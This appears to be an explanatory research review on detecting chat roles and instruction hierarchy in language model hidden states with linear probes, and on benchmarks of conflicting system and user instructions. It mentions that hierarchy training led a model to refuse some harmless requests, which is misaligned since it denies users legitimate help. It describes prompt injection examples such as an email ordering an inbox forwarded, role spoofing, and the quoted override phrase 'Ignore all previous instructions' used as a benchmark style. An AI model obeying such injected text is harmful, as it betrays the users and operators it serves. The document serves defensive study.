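# Linear directions for role and instruction hierarchy in language model activations

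## Roles, authority and directions in hidden states

A chat model is a language model trained for conversation. Its input combines rules from the company that runs the application, requests from a user, the model's own earlier answers, and web pages or files fetched by a program. Developers want the model to give some of these sources more authority than others. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of such models, look for traces of this ranking in the vectors that a model computes as it reads. They ask whether some direction in the space of these vectors separates a user's request from the text of a web page, or whether the vectors can be used to predict, before the answer begins, whose instruction the model will follow when instructions conflict.

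### From a conversation to one stream of tokens

A person using a chat application sees separate turns, but the model receives the whole conversation as one string, which software has split into tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model takes in and produces. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) contrasts these views and points out that the string is all the model has, apart from what training has left in its weights. If someone deletes a turn from the string, the model has no record of it.

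A chat template is the rule software uses to lay out a conversation. It separates the sources with role tags, special tokens that mark where each role's text begins and ends. Suppose a user asks for last night's basketball score. The application's instructions come first, between system markers, followed by the question between user markers, the model's call to a search tool, and the search results between tool markers. The template then adds a marker that opens the assistant's text, and the model predicts what follows one token at a time. The tags differ from model to model, but most experiments deal with the same five roles: system, user, assistant, tool output and, in models that reason before they answer, the model's own reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT).

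In a hosted model, the provider's software inserts the tags, and users cannot insert them. Ye and colleagues explain that typing a reasoning tag into the chat box may only produce separate tokens for the brackets and the word. This makes a tag much harder to forge than a phrase. Around 2020, people who wanted an answer from GPT-3 typed "User:" and "Assistant:" into their prompts by hand, because the model might otherwise continue one question with another. In 2022, ChatGPT replaced these typed labels with tags inserted by software, and developers later added the tool and reasoning roles as they needed them.

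A tag is still only one token among perhaps thousands. An ordinary model processes the words after a tag differently only because it learned to do so in training.

### Which source outranks which

The idea of an explicit ranking goes back to Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They argued that language models often gave a developer's instructions the same priority as text from strangers, and compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. To fix this, they ranked system messages highest, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs, and finally tool outputs.

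A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction when it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. For example, if the system message sets up a car sales bot and the user asks it to speak Spanish, the model should do both. If the user tells the bot to become a gardening helper, the model should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it has no other way to proceed. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on synthetic examples of compatible and incompatible instructions. For incompatible instructions, the target was usually the answer the model would have given without seeing the lower-ranked text. The trained model resisted attacks better, including some kinds absent from the training data, but it also refused or ignored some harmless requests.

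In that paper, the application developer writes the system message. OpenAI's later *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, reserves system messages for OpenAI and gives outside developers a separate role with less authority. "Root" rules rank above both, and no message can override them. "Guidelines" rank lowest and are defaults that even a hint from context can override.

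| Source of the text | Wallace and colleagues, 2024 | OpenAI, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider's fixed rules | no separate level | root (1st) |
| Model provider's adjustable rules | no separate level | system (2nd) |
| Application developer | system message, highest | developer (3rd) |
| End user | user message, medium | user (4th) |
| Model provider's soft defaults | no separate level | guideline (5th) |
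| Model's earlier output | lower | no authority |
| Tool output | lowest | no authority |

A message's role does not fully determine the authority of the text in it. Under the 2025 rules, text that a user quotes has no authority, even between user tags. A higher-ranked instruction can give authority to a tool output, such as when a user asks the model to carry out the steps in a file. If two messages of the same rank conflict, the later one takes precedence. OpenAI also allows the user role to serve as a catch-all for data. Experimenters who treat all text between user tags as having the user's authority are therefore simplifying, usually for good reasons.

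OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced on 29 October 2026 that the Model Spec had been reorganised around five values. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the revision updated the chain of command, which is OpenAI's name for its ranking of instructions and the rules for applying it. Infobae reports that the basic layers remain, with OpenAI setting the limits, developers directing their applications within them, and users steering within the bounds set by both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

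All of this describes intended behavior. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the Model Spec does not claim that models already behave this way, and it lists reasons why they may not. One of these reasons is directly relevant to work with hidden states. A model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. A model that usually obeys the system message therefore may not represent anything like the official ranking internally.

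### Prompt injection

The ranking matters most when someone attacks it, as in prompt injection, where an attacker gets a model to treat text from a low-authority source as an instruction. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, a user asks an email assistant to read out the latest message, the message contains an order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the assistant follows that order. They call an injection indirect when it arrives through third-party content such as an email or a web page, and direct when the end user of the application types it.

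Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking, the attempt to get a model past its safety training. Many jailbreaks do not conflict with any earlier instruction in the conversation. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, count a jailbreak as an injection only if it claims the authority of a more privileged role, as when a user's message imitates a system prompt. Their definition emphasizes a change in apparent source, which might be detectable in a model's internal state.

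### Hidden states, directions and probes

Nearly all current chat models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer adds another vector to it. The vector for one token after one layer is called a hidden state, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens in a model with 24 layers produces 24,000 hidden states. Attention brings information from earlier tokens into each hidden state, so a tag can affect the hidden states of the words after it.

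A direction is a vector in the same space. To project a hidden state h onto a direction d, one multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the length of d:

projection = (h · d) / ‖d‖

Three entries are enough to show the arithmetic, though real hidden states have hundreds or thousands. Let the direction be d = (1, 2, 2), whose length is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. A token with hidden state (2, −1, 3) has a dot product with d of 2 − 2 + 6 = 6, so its projection is 6/3 = 2. A second token, with hidden state (−1, 0, −1), has a projection of −3/3 = −1. If user text tends to have positive projections onto d and tool text negative ones, we would classify the first token as user text and the second as tool text.

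The projection discards most of the information in a hidden state. For example, adding (2, −1, 0) to the first hidden state gives (4, −2, 3), but the projection is still 2 because the added vector is perpendicular to d. This is useful for isolating one property, but it also means that two very different states can have the same projection.

A linear probe is a classifier that learns such a direction from labelled examples. It computes a weighted sum of the entries of a hidden state, adds a constant, and converts the result into a probability. With the standard logistic function and a constant of zero, the projections 2 and −1 above become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.27 that the token is user text.

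For more than two classes, the probe learns one set of weights per class. Ye and colleagues trained a probe of this kind at each layer to tell which of the five role tags enclosed a token. To keep the probe from relying on content, they placed identical passages of web text inside each of the tags. Their "CoTness" is the probability that the probe gives to the reasoning role for one token:

CoTness(t) = P(CoT | hₜ)

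Here hₜ is the hidden state at token t, and Userness and Toolness are the corresponding scores for user text and tool output. A five-way probe has a separating direction for each pair of roles, equal to the difference between their two sets of weights, rather than a single "role direction". The direction from tool to user need not resemble the one from assistant to reasoning.

### What a linear reading can and cannot show

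Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that linear methods work on transformers, despite the network's many nonlinear steps, because of the architecture. The component of attention that carries content from one position to another is linear, as is the final matrix that turns a hidden state into scores for the next token. Suppose such a part reads a feature by taking the dot product of the hidden state with a fixed vector w. Two hidden states that give the same reading can then differ only in directions perpendicular to w, so whatever the part receives about the feature must lie along w, regardless of the surrounding text. Other researchers they cite attribute the success of linear methods to the training objective and the tendencies of gradient descent instead. Both explanations could be true.

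The argument is sound, but it assumes that some linear part of the model reads the feature in question. It gives no independent reason to believe that this is true of role, or of which instruction wins a conflict. The supporting tests used four language models and eight classification tasks, including countries, animals and emotions, so evidence about roles has to come from experiments on roles.

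A linear probe can also fail to find information that a network uses. Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on modular division, replacing its usual linear output with a small nonlinear network. That network reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. The linear probe also succeeded in some training runs, where the model arranged its numbers in a circular pattern. Unlike this toy model, chat models have a linear output stage, but their middle layers also contain nonlinear parts. A linear probe's failure at some layer is therefore only weak evidence that the information is absent there.

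A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains information in a form an outside observer can extract, but the model may not use that information. With the toy vectors, suppose the next layer reads the hidden state only along e = (2, −2, 1), which is perpendicular to the probe's direction d. The token at (2, −1, 3) has a projection of 2 on d and 3 on e. Adding d to the hidden state gives (3, 1, 5), which raises the projection on d to 5 and leaves the projection on e at 3. The probe's output therefore indicates a large change in role, although the next layer receives the same input as before.

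High accuracy alone cannot rule this out. A correlation between the reading and the model's later behaviour is better evidence, though a third factor might drive both. The most direct check is to steer the model, changing its hidden state along the direction as it runs, and see whether its behaviour changes too.

### Three things a direction may track

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page that contains a hidden command to upload a private file. A researcher could try to read at least three facts about this situation from the hidden states.

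A role probe estimates which role the model takes each token of a command to have. The tags may give the command's true role as tool output while the model's internal state resembles its state for user text. Ye and colleagues argue that such mismatches make prompt injection work.

Another is the outcome of the conflict, meaning whether the response carries out only the user's request or the hidden command as well. This is a property of the whole trial, and nobody can label it until the model has answered. The same question arises without an attacker. If the system message requires English and the user asks for French, both instructions are legitimate and their sources are clear, but the answer could be in either language.

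Whether a page contains an injected instruction depends on what someone wrote there, not on whether the attack succeeds. A perfect injection detector could therefore give the same reading for a model that obeys the instruction and for one that ignores it.

The three do not always occur together. A model might correctly identify the command as tool output and still carry it out, in which case it has failed to apply the hierarchy. Or it might mistake the command for user text and still refuse, because requests for private files resemble attacks from its training. Ye and colleagues call this kind of resistance attack memorisation and contrast it with role perception, a distinction they take from earlier work. They expect memorisation to fail when an attacker finds a new phrasing, whereas a model that correctly identifies text as tool output can disregard commands in it however they are worded.

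Outputs alone often can't show whether a model misperceived a role or ignored its ranking. In earlier studies, researchers moved an instruction from one role to another and found that the response often stayed the same. As Ye and colleagues observe, the model may have misperceived the role, or it may have perceived the role and ignored the ranking. This ambiguity is a good reason to examine hidden states, but a probe's training data can reintroduce ambiguity. If every tool text in the training set contains an attack and no user text does, the probe can reach full accuracy by tracking either role or attack, and researchers can't tell which from its score.

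### Telling roles apart is not ranking them

A role probe classifies text by role but does not rank the roles, as an instruction hierarchy does. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines an explicit ranking for any number of levels, uses five, and treats a violation at the top level as more severe than one at the bottom. Five levels form ten pairs, and in each pair one level should take precedence over the other.

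A five-way role probe does not measure which role takes priority in any of the ten pairs. Five roles can be ranked in 120 ways, and a probe that identifies every role correctly would be just as accurate on a model that obeyed web pages over system messages. High accuracy shows only that the model has the role information it would need to apply a hierarchy.

Testing whether a model ranks roles requires comparing them. A researcher can give two roles conflicting instructions, see which instruction the model follows, and then swap them to check that the result depends on the role and not the wording. Inside the model, one could look for a single direction on which system text scores highest on average, user text next and tool output lowest. That would be a stronger finding than mere separation between the roles, but it could arise by chance. Since a direction can point either way, the intended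 order and its reverse both count, so three averages would match one time in three if all orders were equally likely. Position could also produce the order, because the system message usually opens the prompt and tool output tends to arrive late.

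## Building the data: constant text under different tags, and conflicting instructions

To train a role probe, researchers need text whose role they know in advance. For a conflict-outcome probe, they need prompts with two instructions that can't both be followed, plus a record of which one the model followed. In both datasets, wording, position and topic shouldn't vary with the label, or the probe may learn them instead.

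### Why ordinary conversations mislead a probe

Every token in a real conversation log already sits between known tags, but a role probe trained on such logs could learn the style of the text instead of the tag, because the two almost always match. Users ask questions and give short orders, tools return tables and web pages, and a model's reasoning often opens with a phrase like "The user wants".

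Ye and colleagues want to know whether a model can internally represent text as user text when it sounds like a user's but has a different tag. They couldn't test this with a probe that had learned style and tag together.

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in training the language model itself. The paper distinguishes two kinds of cue to a message's role, its content (style and meaning) and its structure (the surrounding tokens). A model could work out roles from content alone, because short instructions are likely to come from users and structured data from tools, or it could look back to the most recent tag. Both methods are nearly perfect on ordinary training data, so training on that data doesn't favour tags over content. A probe fitted to the same data could also rely on either cue.

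### The same text inside every tag

Ye and colleagues start with text that has no role. For each model, they sample 250 passages of 1,024 tokens each from C4 and Dolma3, two large collections of pretraining text. They then put a copy of each passage inside each role's tags. With five roles, this makes about 1,250 sequences, or 1.28 million tokens of passage text. Some of their experiments use only a subset of the roles.

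One snippet in their write-up reads "Beginners BBQ Class!". The words around "BBQ" are the same in every copy and only the tag differs, so any systematic difference in that token's hidden states between copies must come from the tag.

They define a role tag as the whole sequence of tokens that the chat template requires to open or close a role, which often includes the role's name and line breaks as well as special tokens. They exclude all of these from the probe's training data and collect hidden states only from the passage. Otherwise the probe could succeed by detecting the tag tokens themselves, which would show nothing about how the model represents the words that follow. Because each hidden state in these models depends only on the tokens up to that point, the closing tag can't affect the passage, so the probe has to use whatever effect the opening tag has on the hidden states of later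 words.

The reasoning role complicates the tagging because many reasoning models nest their reasoning inside the assistant's turn. The template opens the turn, opens a reasoning block, closes it, and then begins the final answer. Ye and colleagues place the passage inside the block for the reasoning copies and after a closed block, where a real answer would appear, for the assistant copies.

If the reasoning block were empty, the passage would always start at the same short distance from the reasoning tags, and the probe could learn that distance instead of the role. Ye and colleagues therefore fill the block with random text of varying length and discard the filler's hidden states. But the filler makes the assistant passages start later in the sequence than the others, and because hidden states carry information about position, the probe could learn "late" as a stand-in for "assistant".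 To prevent this, they add matching filler to the start of all the other sequences, before the role tags.

With an invented filler length of 200 tokens, three of the copies would look like this:

| Role of the copy | What comes before the passage |
|---|---|
| User | 200 filler tokens, user tag |
| Reasoning | 200 filler tokens, assistant tag, opening reasoning tag |
| Assistant | assistant tag, opening reasoning tag, 200 filler tokens, closing reasoning tag |

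All three passages start at about the same place, as does the system copy, although a system message normally opens the prompt. The probe therefore had no chance to associate position with the system role, so researchers can later test how much position alone affects the system score.

These tightly controlled prompts look very different from the ones a model receives in ordinary use. In one, for example, a web page appears alone between system tags, after a run of random words. A probe could pick up on a regularity found only in such prompts, so Ye and colleagues accept a probe only if it passes two tests: high accuracy on held-out neutral passages, and correct identification of roles in real conversations, which were absent from its training data. The second test guards well against artefacts of the synthetic data. It is weaker evidence that the probe responds to tags, because tags and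 style agree in real conversations, and a probe could pass by responding to either.

### Variations on the design

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a study of prompt injection detectors, rebuilds this dataset for a Qwen and a Gemma model, from the open-weight families of Alibaba and Google. It uses 700 web documents, 630 for fitting the probe and 70 for validation. The split is by document, so all copies of a text stay on the same side. Otherwise, the validation score would partly reflect text that the probe had already seen under another tag.

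Edelman and colleagues train probes on text that has the format of a conversation but only random tokens as content. Neutral web text, by contrast, has a style, arguably one closer to what a browsing tool returns than to what a user types. A probe can't use that style to guess the label, since every role gets the same passages. But a tag may affect text that suits it differently from text that doesn't. Random tokens reduce that worry because they have no style to suit any role.

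Random tokens are also further from anything the model saw in training, so it isn't obvious that a probe fitted to them would work on real messages. Edelman and colleagues report that it does, at least for detecting tool outputs that impersonate a user. In the conversation format, the model also has to determine which of several tags applies to a given word, whereas a sequence from Ye and colleagues contains a passage in only one role. However, the conversation format requires the experimenter to make sure that the order of the turns doesn't reveal the role.

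None of these datasets contains a conflict between instructions, so they can't show which role a model obeys.

### Two instructions that no answer can satisfy

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) built a dataset for conflict-outcome probes in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. They took inspiration from *IHEval* (2025), a benchmark of 3,538 examples across nine tasks, in which instructions from system messages, users, conversation history and tool outputs either agree or conflict. Their own examples use only system and user instructions, within a single exchange.

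The benchmark from Balp-Straffon and colleagues has 41 pairs of incompatible constraints on a model's answer. One constraint in a pair might require JSON, a structured data format, and the other plain English. Other pairs set English against Spanish, past tense against present, or bullet points against numbered lists. Nearly all concern format, wording or style, which a program can check without another language model. The researchers acknowledge that it is an open question whether models resolve conflicts over dangerous requests in the same way.

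Each pair appears in four conditions. In one pair, the first constraint is to begin the answer with "Hello" and the second is to begin it with "Greetings". If the task is to explain photosynthesis, the conditions are:

| Condition | System message | User message |
|---|---|---|
| A, system baseline | "Hello" rule | task |
| B, user baseline | none | "Hello" rule, task |
| C, conflict | "Hello" rule | "Greetings" rule, task |
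| D, same-message control | no rule | "Hello" rule, "Greetings" rule, task |

The baselines test whether a model can follow each rule when no other instruction conflicts with it. All eight models in the study did so more than 94% of the time, whichever message contained the rule, so the difficulty of the rules can't explain a low score in the conflict condition.

The dataset also includes each conflict with the two rules swapped, so that "Greetings" goes in the system message and "Hello" comes from the user. The swap is necessary because in many pairs a model would tend to follow one rule even without being told to. For example, one pair sets capital letters against normal capitalisation, and a model that ignored both rules would usually write in normal capitalisation. Averaging over both assignments cancels this preference.

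In the conflict condition, Balp-Straffon and colleagues also vary the wording of the system and user rules. The system rule comes in five styles: bare, with an order to comply whatever the user asks, with a claim of absolute priority, as part of the assistant's identity, or as a safety policy. The user's rule is either stated plainly or accompanied by a claim that the system instructions have changed, an appeal to helpfulness, a plea, or the opening "Ignore all previous instructions." With 25 combinations of styles and 50 tasks, the conflict condition has 41 × 2 × 25 × 50 = 102,500 prompts. The other three conditions don't use these combinations and have 41 × 2 × 50 = 4,100 prompts each, for a total of 114,800 prompts per model.

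### Deciding who won

A program labels each conflict trial by checking the model's answer, so the quality of the labels depends on that program. For 14 of the 41 pairs, the check gives a yes or no, such as whether the whole response parses as JSON. For the other 27, it gives a score, such as the share of letters that are capitals, and the researchers must choose a threshold.

A program chooses a separate cutoff for each model and each pair. It tries every value from 0.001 to 1.000 and looks for cutoffs that classify the baseline answers well, where only one rule applies and so the correct label is known. It also favours cutoffs that few conflict answers fall near, so that a small change in wording rarely flips a label. This is sensible for one model at a time, but because the cutoffs can differ between models, small differences in compliance between two models are less reliable than large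 ones.

Answers to conflicting instructions are harder to label than baseline answers because some models refuse, follow half a rule, or discuss the contradiction before answering. An answer that promises to avoid the word "however" contains the word, so a program that only searches for it would assign the wrong label. Gemma-3-27B commented on the conflict in 34.3% of its answers and Gemma-4-E4B in 15.2%, compared with 6.3% or less for the other models, so this kind of error could have been much more common for some models than for others.

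Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore audited the labels against the answers, especially for scores near the cutoff, refusals and comments on the conflict. They changed a checking program only if the change made the conflict labels more accurate without harming the baselines. They revised 19 of the 41 programs over three rounds and found no severe errors in the final audit.

Auditing the labels on ordinary answers doesn't guarantee that the labels on unusual ones are correct. The program that labels tense mostly counts past-tense verbs, and it labels an answer as present tense if it finds none. When the researchers later altered a model's hidden states, the model produced an answer in the future tense, which the program counted as following a system rule requiring the present tense.

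### System compliance rate and System Authority Delta

Balp-Straffon and colleagues report two main measures. The system compliance rate (SCR) is the share of conflict trials in which the answer follows the system's rule and not the user's:

SCR = (answers that follow only the system's rule) / (all answers in condition C)

This rate is lowered by answers that obey the user, satisfy neither rule, or are counted as satisfying both. A rate of 0.10 therefore doesn't imply that the other 90% of answers obeyed the user.

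A raw rate also mixes the authority of the system message with other advantages. The system's rule comes before the user's, for one thing, and a model might simply favour whichever rule comes first. The System Authority Delta (SAD) compares the conflict with the same two rules inside a single user message:

SAD = SCR(bare) − D(first)

Here SCR(bare) uses only the bare prompt styles, and D(first) is the share of same-message trials in which the model follows the first rule. A positive value means that the model follows a rule more often when it is in the system message than when it comes first in the user's message.

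This example uses the "Hello" and "Greetings" pair with invented numbers and 100 answers per arrangement. With the "Hello" rule in the system message, 30 answers begin with "Hello". With the "Greetings" rule there, 10 begin with "Greetings". The balanced compliance rate is (0.30 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.20. When both rules are in one user message, 50 answers begin with "Hello" if that rule comes first, and 40 begin with "Greetings" if that one does, so D(first) is (0.50 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.45. The delta is 0.20 − 0.45 = −0.25, which means that moving the first rule to the system message lowers compliance with it by 25 percentage points.

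A model that always began with "Hello", regardless of its instructions, would score 1 in one arrangement and 0 in the other. Its balanced rate would be 0.5 in both conditions, giving a delta of zero, which is correct for a model that ignores roles. A compliance rate of 0.5 therefore doesn't by itself show that a model gives the system partial priority.

### How eight models behaved

Averaged over the grid of styles, compliance ranged from 0.10 to 0.96. The lowest rate belonged to Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. Balp-Straffon and colleagues sort the models into three groups by their delta:

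| Model | System Authority Delta | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 | hierarchy |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 | hierarchy |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 | hierarchy |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 | no channel effect |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 | no channel effect |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 | anti-hierarchy |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 | anti-hierarchy |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 | anti-hierarchy |

The definition limits what the unreported same-message compliance rates can be. Llama-3.1-8B must have followed the first rule in at least 29% of same-message trials, because a compliance rate can't fall below zero. Gemma-4-31B followed it in at most 55% of its same-message trials, because its rate under conflict can't exceed 100%.

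Gemma-3-27B provides an accidental check on the measure. Its chat template has no system role and adds the system text to the user's turn, so the conflict prompt and the same-message control are almost identical. As expected, the delta is close to zero.

Within the Gemma-4 family, the delta increases with size, from −0.03 for the smallest model to +0.45 for the largest. Three models from one developer are weak evidence for a general trend, and Llama-3.3-70B, the largest of the eight models, has one of the most negative deltas. Differences in training could easily matter more than size.

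The styles affected the groups differently. When the user's message began by telling the model to ignore earlier instructions, compliance fell to 0.02 or less on both Llamas, but none of the three hierarchy models had a comparable drop. A system message that claimed absolute priority raised compliance by 27 points over the bare version on gpt-oss-20b. The same claim had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B, so developers can't count on sterner wording to fix a weak system prompt.

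Balp-Straffon and colleagues chose Llama-3.1-8B for most of their work on hidden states because it rarely obeys the system prompt. An intervention that makes it comply has to overcome a strong tendency not to, so a large rise in compliance is unlikely to be due to chance. However, their most detailed results therefore describe a model at one extreme of the range of obedience.

### Conflicts between social ranks

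An older dataset compares the system-user ranking with rankings familiar from everyday life. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) expanded an earlier benchmark from 1,200 prompts to 120,000 and ran them on Llama-3.1-8B. The conflicting instructions concern the answer's language, word count, sentence count, whether it contains certain keywords, and how often it repeats them. In one prompt about the popularity of *Star Wars*, the system message requires at least ten sentences and the user message requires fewer than five.

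Zeng created 30 variations of each type and presented them in four framings. One puts one constraint in the system message and the other in the user message. The other three put both constraints in the user message and attribute them to a chief executive and an intern, to the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, or to a majority and a minority of people. Each answer gets one of three labels, depending on whether it satisfies the higher-ranked constraint, the lower-ranked one, or neither. For example, an answer that mixes two languages counts as "neither" if each constraint required a single language. Balp-Straffon and colleagues drop the "neither" answers when they train their probes, whereas Zeng keeps them as a separate class.

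This design lets Zeng test whether a model that respects one kind of authority represents another kind in the same way. An early result suggests a large difference. Zeng calculated how much the words of each constraint contributed, through attention, to the model's score for the first token of its answer. The system's constraint contributed at least as much as the user's in 6.52% of prompts, while the majority's contributed at least as much as the minority's in 71.01%. These figures measure influence on the first token, not on the finished answer, though Zeng notes that they fit earlier findings about behaviour.

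The two framings differ in how they present the constraints as well as in the kind of authority. In the system-user version, special tokens separate the constraints, and the wording doesn't indicate which ranks higher. In the majority version, both constraints are in the same message, and one comes with a sentence about what over 90% of professionals do. A model could respond strongly to that sentence without generally favoring social rank over roles.

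### Position, role and message boundaries

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Position, Role or Label?* that moving an instruction from one source to another usually changes three things at once: its position in the prompt, the chat role that carries it, and any label that names its source, such as "Operator policy". They varied these separately, keeping the text of the instructions fixed, and tested 14 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families. Most of the models ran both with and without reasoning, which made 26 configurations.

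One of their experiments is directly relevant to the System Authority Delta. It placed a user's instruction and a conflicting saved note either together in one user message or in two separate user messages. With one message, the model followed the first instruction in 72% to 95% of the trials in which it followed either. With two messages, that share was only 23% to 63%. Splitting the message lowered the share by 20 to 61 percentage points, even though the conflict involved no system message.

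In Balp-Straffon and colleagues' benchmark, the same-message control puts both rules in one message, while the conflict condition splits them across two. Their delta therefore includes the effects of both the split and the system role. Suppose a model follows the first rule 80% of the time when both rules are in one message and 50% of the time when they are in two user messages, and that the system role adds nothing. Its delta would be −0.30, which would place it in the anti-hierarchy group even though it doesn't treat the system message as inferior.

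This could account for some or all of the negative values, but nobody has shown that it does. Laddha and colleagues didn't test the Llama or Gemma models, and the only model in both studies is gpt-oss-20b. For that model, the split would push the delta down, so the observed +0.20 may understate what the role contributes. A further condition with the two rules in separate user messages would show whether the split is responsible. Until someone runs it, a negative delta is best taken to show only that the first rule does worse when it moves to the system message.

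Another comparison by Laddha and colleagues comes closer to isolating the role. They put the same labelled policy first in the prompt, either as a real system message (a developer message on gpt-oss) or as a user message. In tasks where the model had to choose a tool or a place to write a file, the policy prevailed less often as a system message than as a user message in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 points. This is surprising for gpt-oss, whose developer trained it to rank system and developer messages above the user's. The result suggests that how a model ranks roles in one kind of task may not carry over to another. It doesn't show that the role has no authority, because these tasks differ from following formatting rules and the user-message version still carried a label announcing an operator's policy.

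The conflict datasets have a different gap from the role-probe data. In Balp-Straffon and colleagues' prompts, the tags are always truthful and the system's rule always comes first. When Llama-3.1-8B answers "Greetings" in violation of that rule, the label shows only that the model followed the user's instruction, whether it misidentified the role or failed to apply the ranking. Role scores for the same prompts could help separate these cases, but a probe trained only on the outcome has no examples that distinguish them.

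## Fitting a direction and choosing layer and position

Researchers run labelled prompts through the model, save the hidden states and fit a direction to them. They have to choose a fitting method, a layer and a token position. The method alone makes a large difference. On the same conflicts in Llama-3.1-8B, three standard methods reached peak accuracies from 0.81 to 0.97, and the directions they found were nearly perpendicular to each other.

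A conflict-outcome probe is the easiest to start with because it has only two classes. Let μ₁ be the mean hidden state over trials in which the model followed the system's rule, and μ₀ the mean over trials in which it followed the user's. All the hidden states come from the same layer and position.

### Difference of class means

The simplest direction points from one mean to the other:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

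A new trial gets the label of the class whose projected mean is closer to w · h. Fitting requires computing two averages and no optimisation, so the result is fairly stable even with few examples.

The method ignores how widely trials scatter around their class mean. This doesn't matter if the scatter is the same in every direction and in both classes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the mass-mean direction described below then points the same way as this method's direction.

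The difference of means is a natural choice for steering because adding it to the average user-following state gives the average system-following state. Sadeghi and Becker point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) that it has the same direction as the vector used in contrastive activation addition, a common steering method, though its length may differ.

### The mass-mean direction

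In a real model the scatter is very uneven. Trials with the same outcome may differ enormously in some directions, perhaps because their topics differ, and hardly at all in others. The mass-mean direction corrects for this:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. It measures how much each entry of the hidden states varies, and how each pair of entries varies together, after subtracting from each hidden state its class mean. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions where trials of the same class differ a lot and more weight to directions where they differ little.

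Marks and Tegmark (2023) introduced the term "mass-mean" in *The Geometry of Truth*, where they looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. They used it for both the plain difference and the corrected version, and recommended the correction when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Here it means only the corrected version. Statisticians call the corrected version Fisher's linear discriminant, the direction with the largest ratio of between-class to within-class variance.

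If both classes are Gaussian (bell-shaped in every direction) with the same covariance, no other classifier does better on average. Suppose the two outcomes are equally common. The log odds that a hidden state h belongs to a system-following trial are then

½(h − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₀) − ½(h − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₁)

Multiplied out, both terms contain ½hᵀΣ⁻¹h, which cancels. What remains is linear in h:

log odds = w · (h − m), where w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) and m = (μ₁ + μ₀)/2

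If the classes had different covariances, the quadratic part would not cancel and the best boundary would be curved.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose hidden states had only two entries, with a difference between class means of (2, 1) and a within-class covariance of diag(4, 0.04). Within each class, the entries then vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.2. The class means differ more in the first entry, but by only one standard deviation, compared with five in the second.

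Write Δ for the mean difference and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution. For equal Gaussian classes and a threshold at the midpoint, a direction w has an accuracy of

accuracy = Φ( w · Δ / (2√(wᵀΣw)) )

The numerator is the distance between the projected means, and the square root is the standard deviation of the projections within a class.

For the difference of means, w = (2, 1). The projected means are 4 + 1 = 5 apart and the variance is 4 × 4 + 1 × 0.04 = 16.04, so the standard deviation is about 4.0. The accuracy is Φ(0.62), or about 73%. For the mass-mean direction, w = (2/4, 1/0.04) = (0.5, 25). The projected means are 1 + 25 = 26 apart and the variance is also 26, so the standard deviation is about 5.1. The accuracy is Φ(2.55), or about 99.5%.

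The difference of means does badly because it gives the noisier entry twice the weight of the cleaner one. Using the second entry alone would give about 99.4% accuracy. The cosine between the two directions is 26/(√5 × 25.005), or about 0.47, which is an angle of 62 degrees.

The two directions can give opposite predictions for the same trial. With the midpoint at the origin, the class means are (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5). A trial at (−2, 0.6) scores −4 + 0.6 = −3.4 on the difference of means, which predicts that the user wins. On the mass-mean direction it scores −1 + 15 = 14, which predicts that the system wins with odds of over a million to one. The mass-mean prediction is the sensible one because the trial's second entry is 5.5 standard deviations from the user-following mean and only 0.5 from the system-following mean.

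A direction that classifies well can still poorly describe how the classes differ. In the example, the classes differ mostly in the first entry, but the mass-mean direction points almost entirely along the second. Correlated entries can make the mismatch worse. Suppose the class averages differ by 1 in the first entry and are equal in the second, both entries have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The mass-mean direction is then proportional to (1, −0.9). Subtracting the second entry removes most of the noise in the first and raises accuracy from 69% to 87%, but it puts nearly half the weight on an entry whose average is the same in both classes.

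Sadeghi and Becker describe this as a difference between the probe's filter and the direction along which the classes differ. They also show that multiplying the mass-mean direction, which is the filter, by the total covariance of the hidden states gives the direction along which the classes differ. In the first example, this turns (0.5, 25) into (15, 7.5), which is 7.5 times the mean difference.

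### When the covariance has no inverse

A covariance matrix for hidden states with thousands of entries has an inverse only if there are more examples than entries. The usual remedy is to add a small constant λ to every variance before inverting:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

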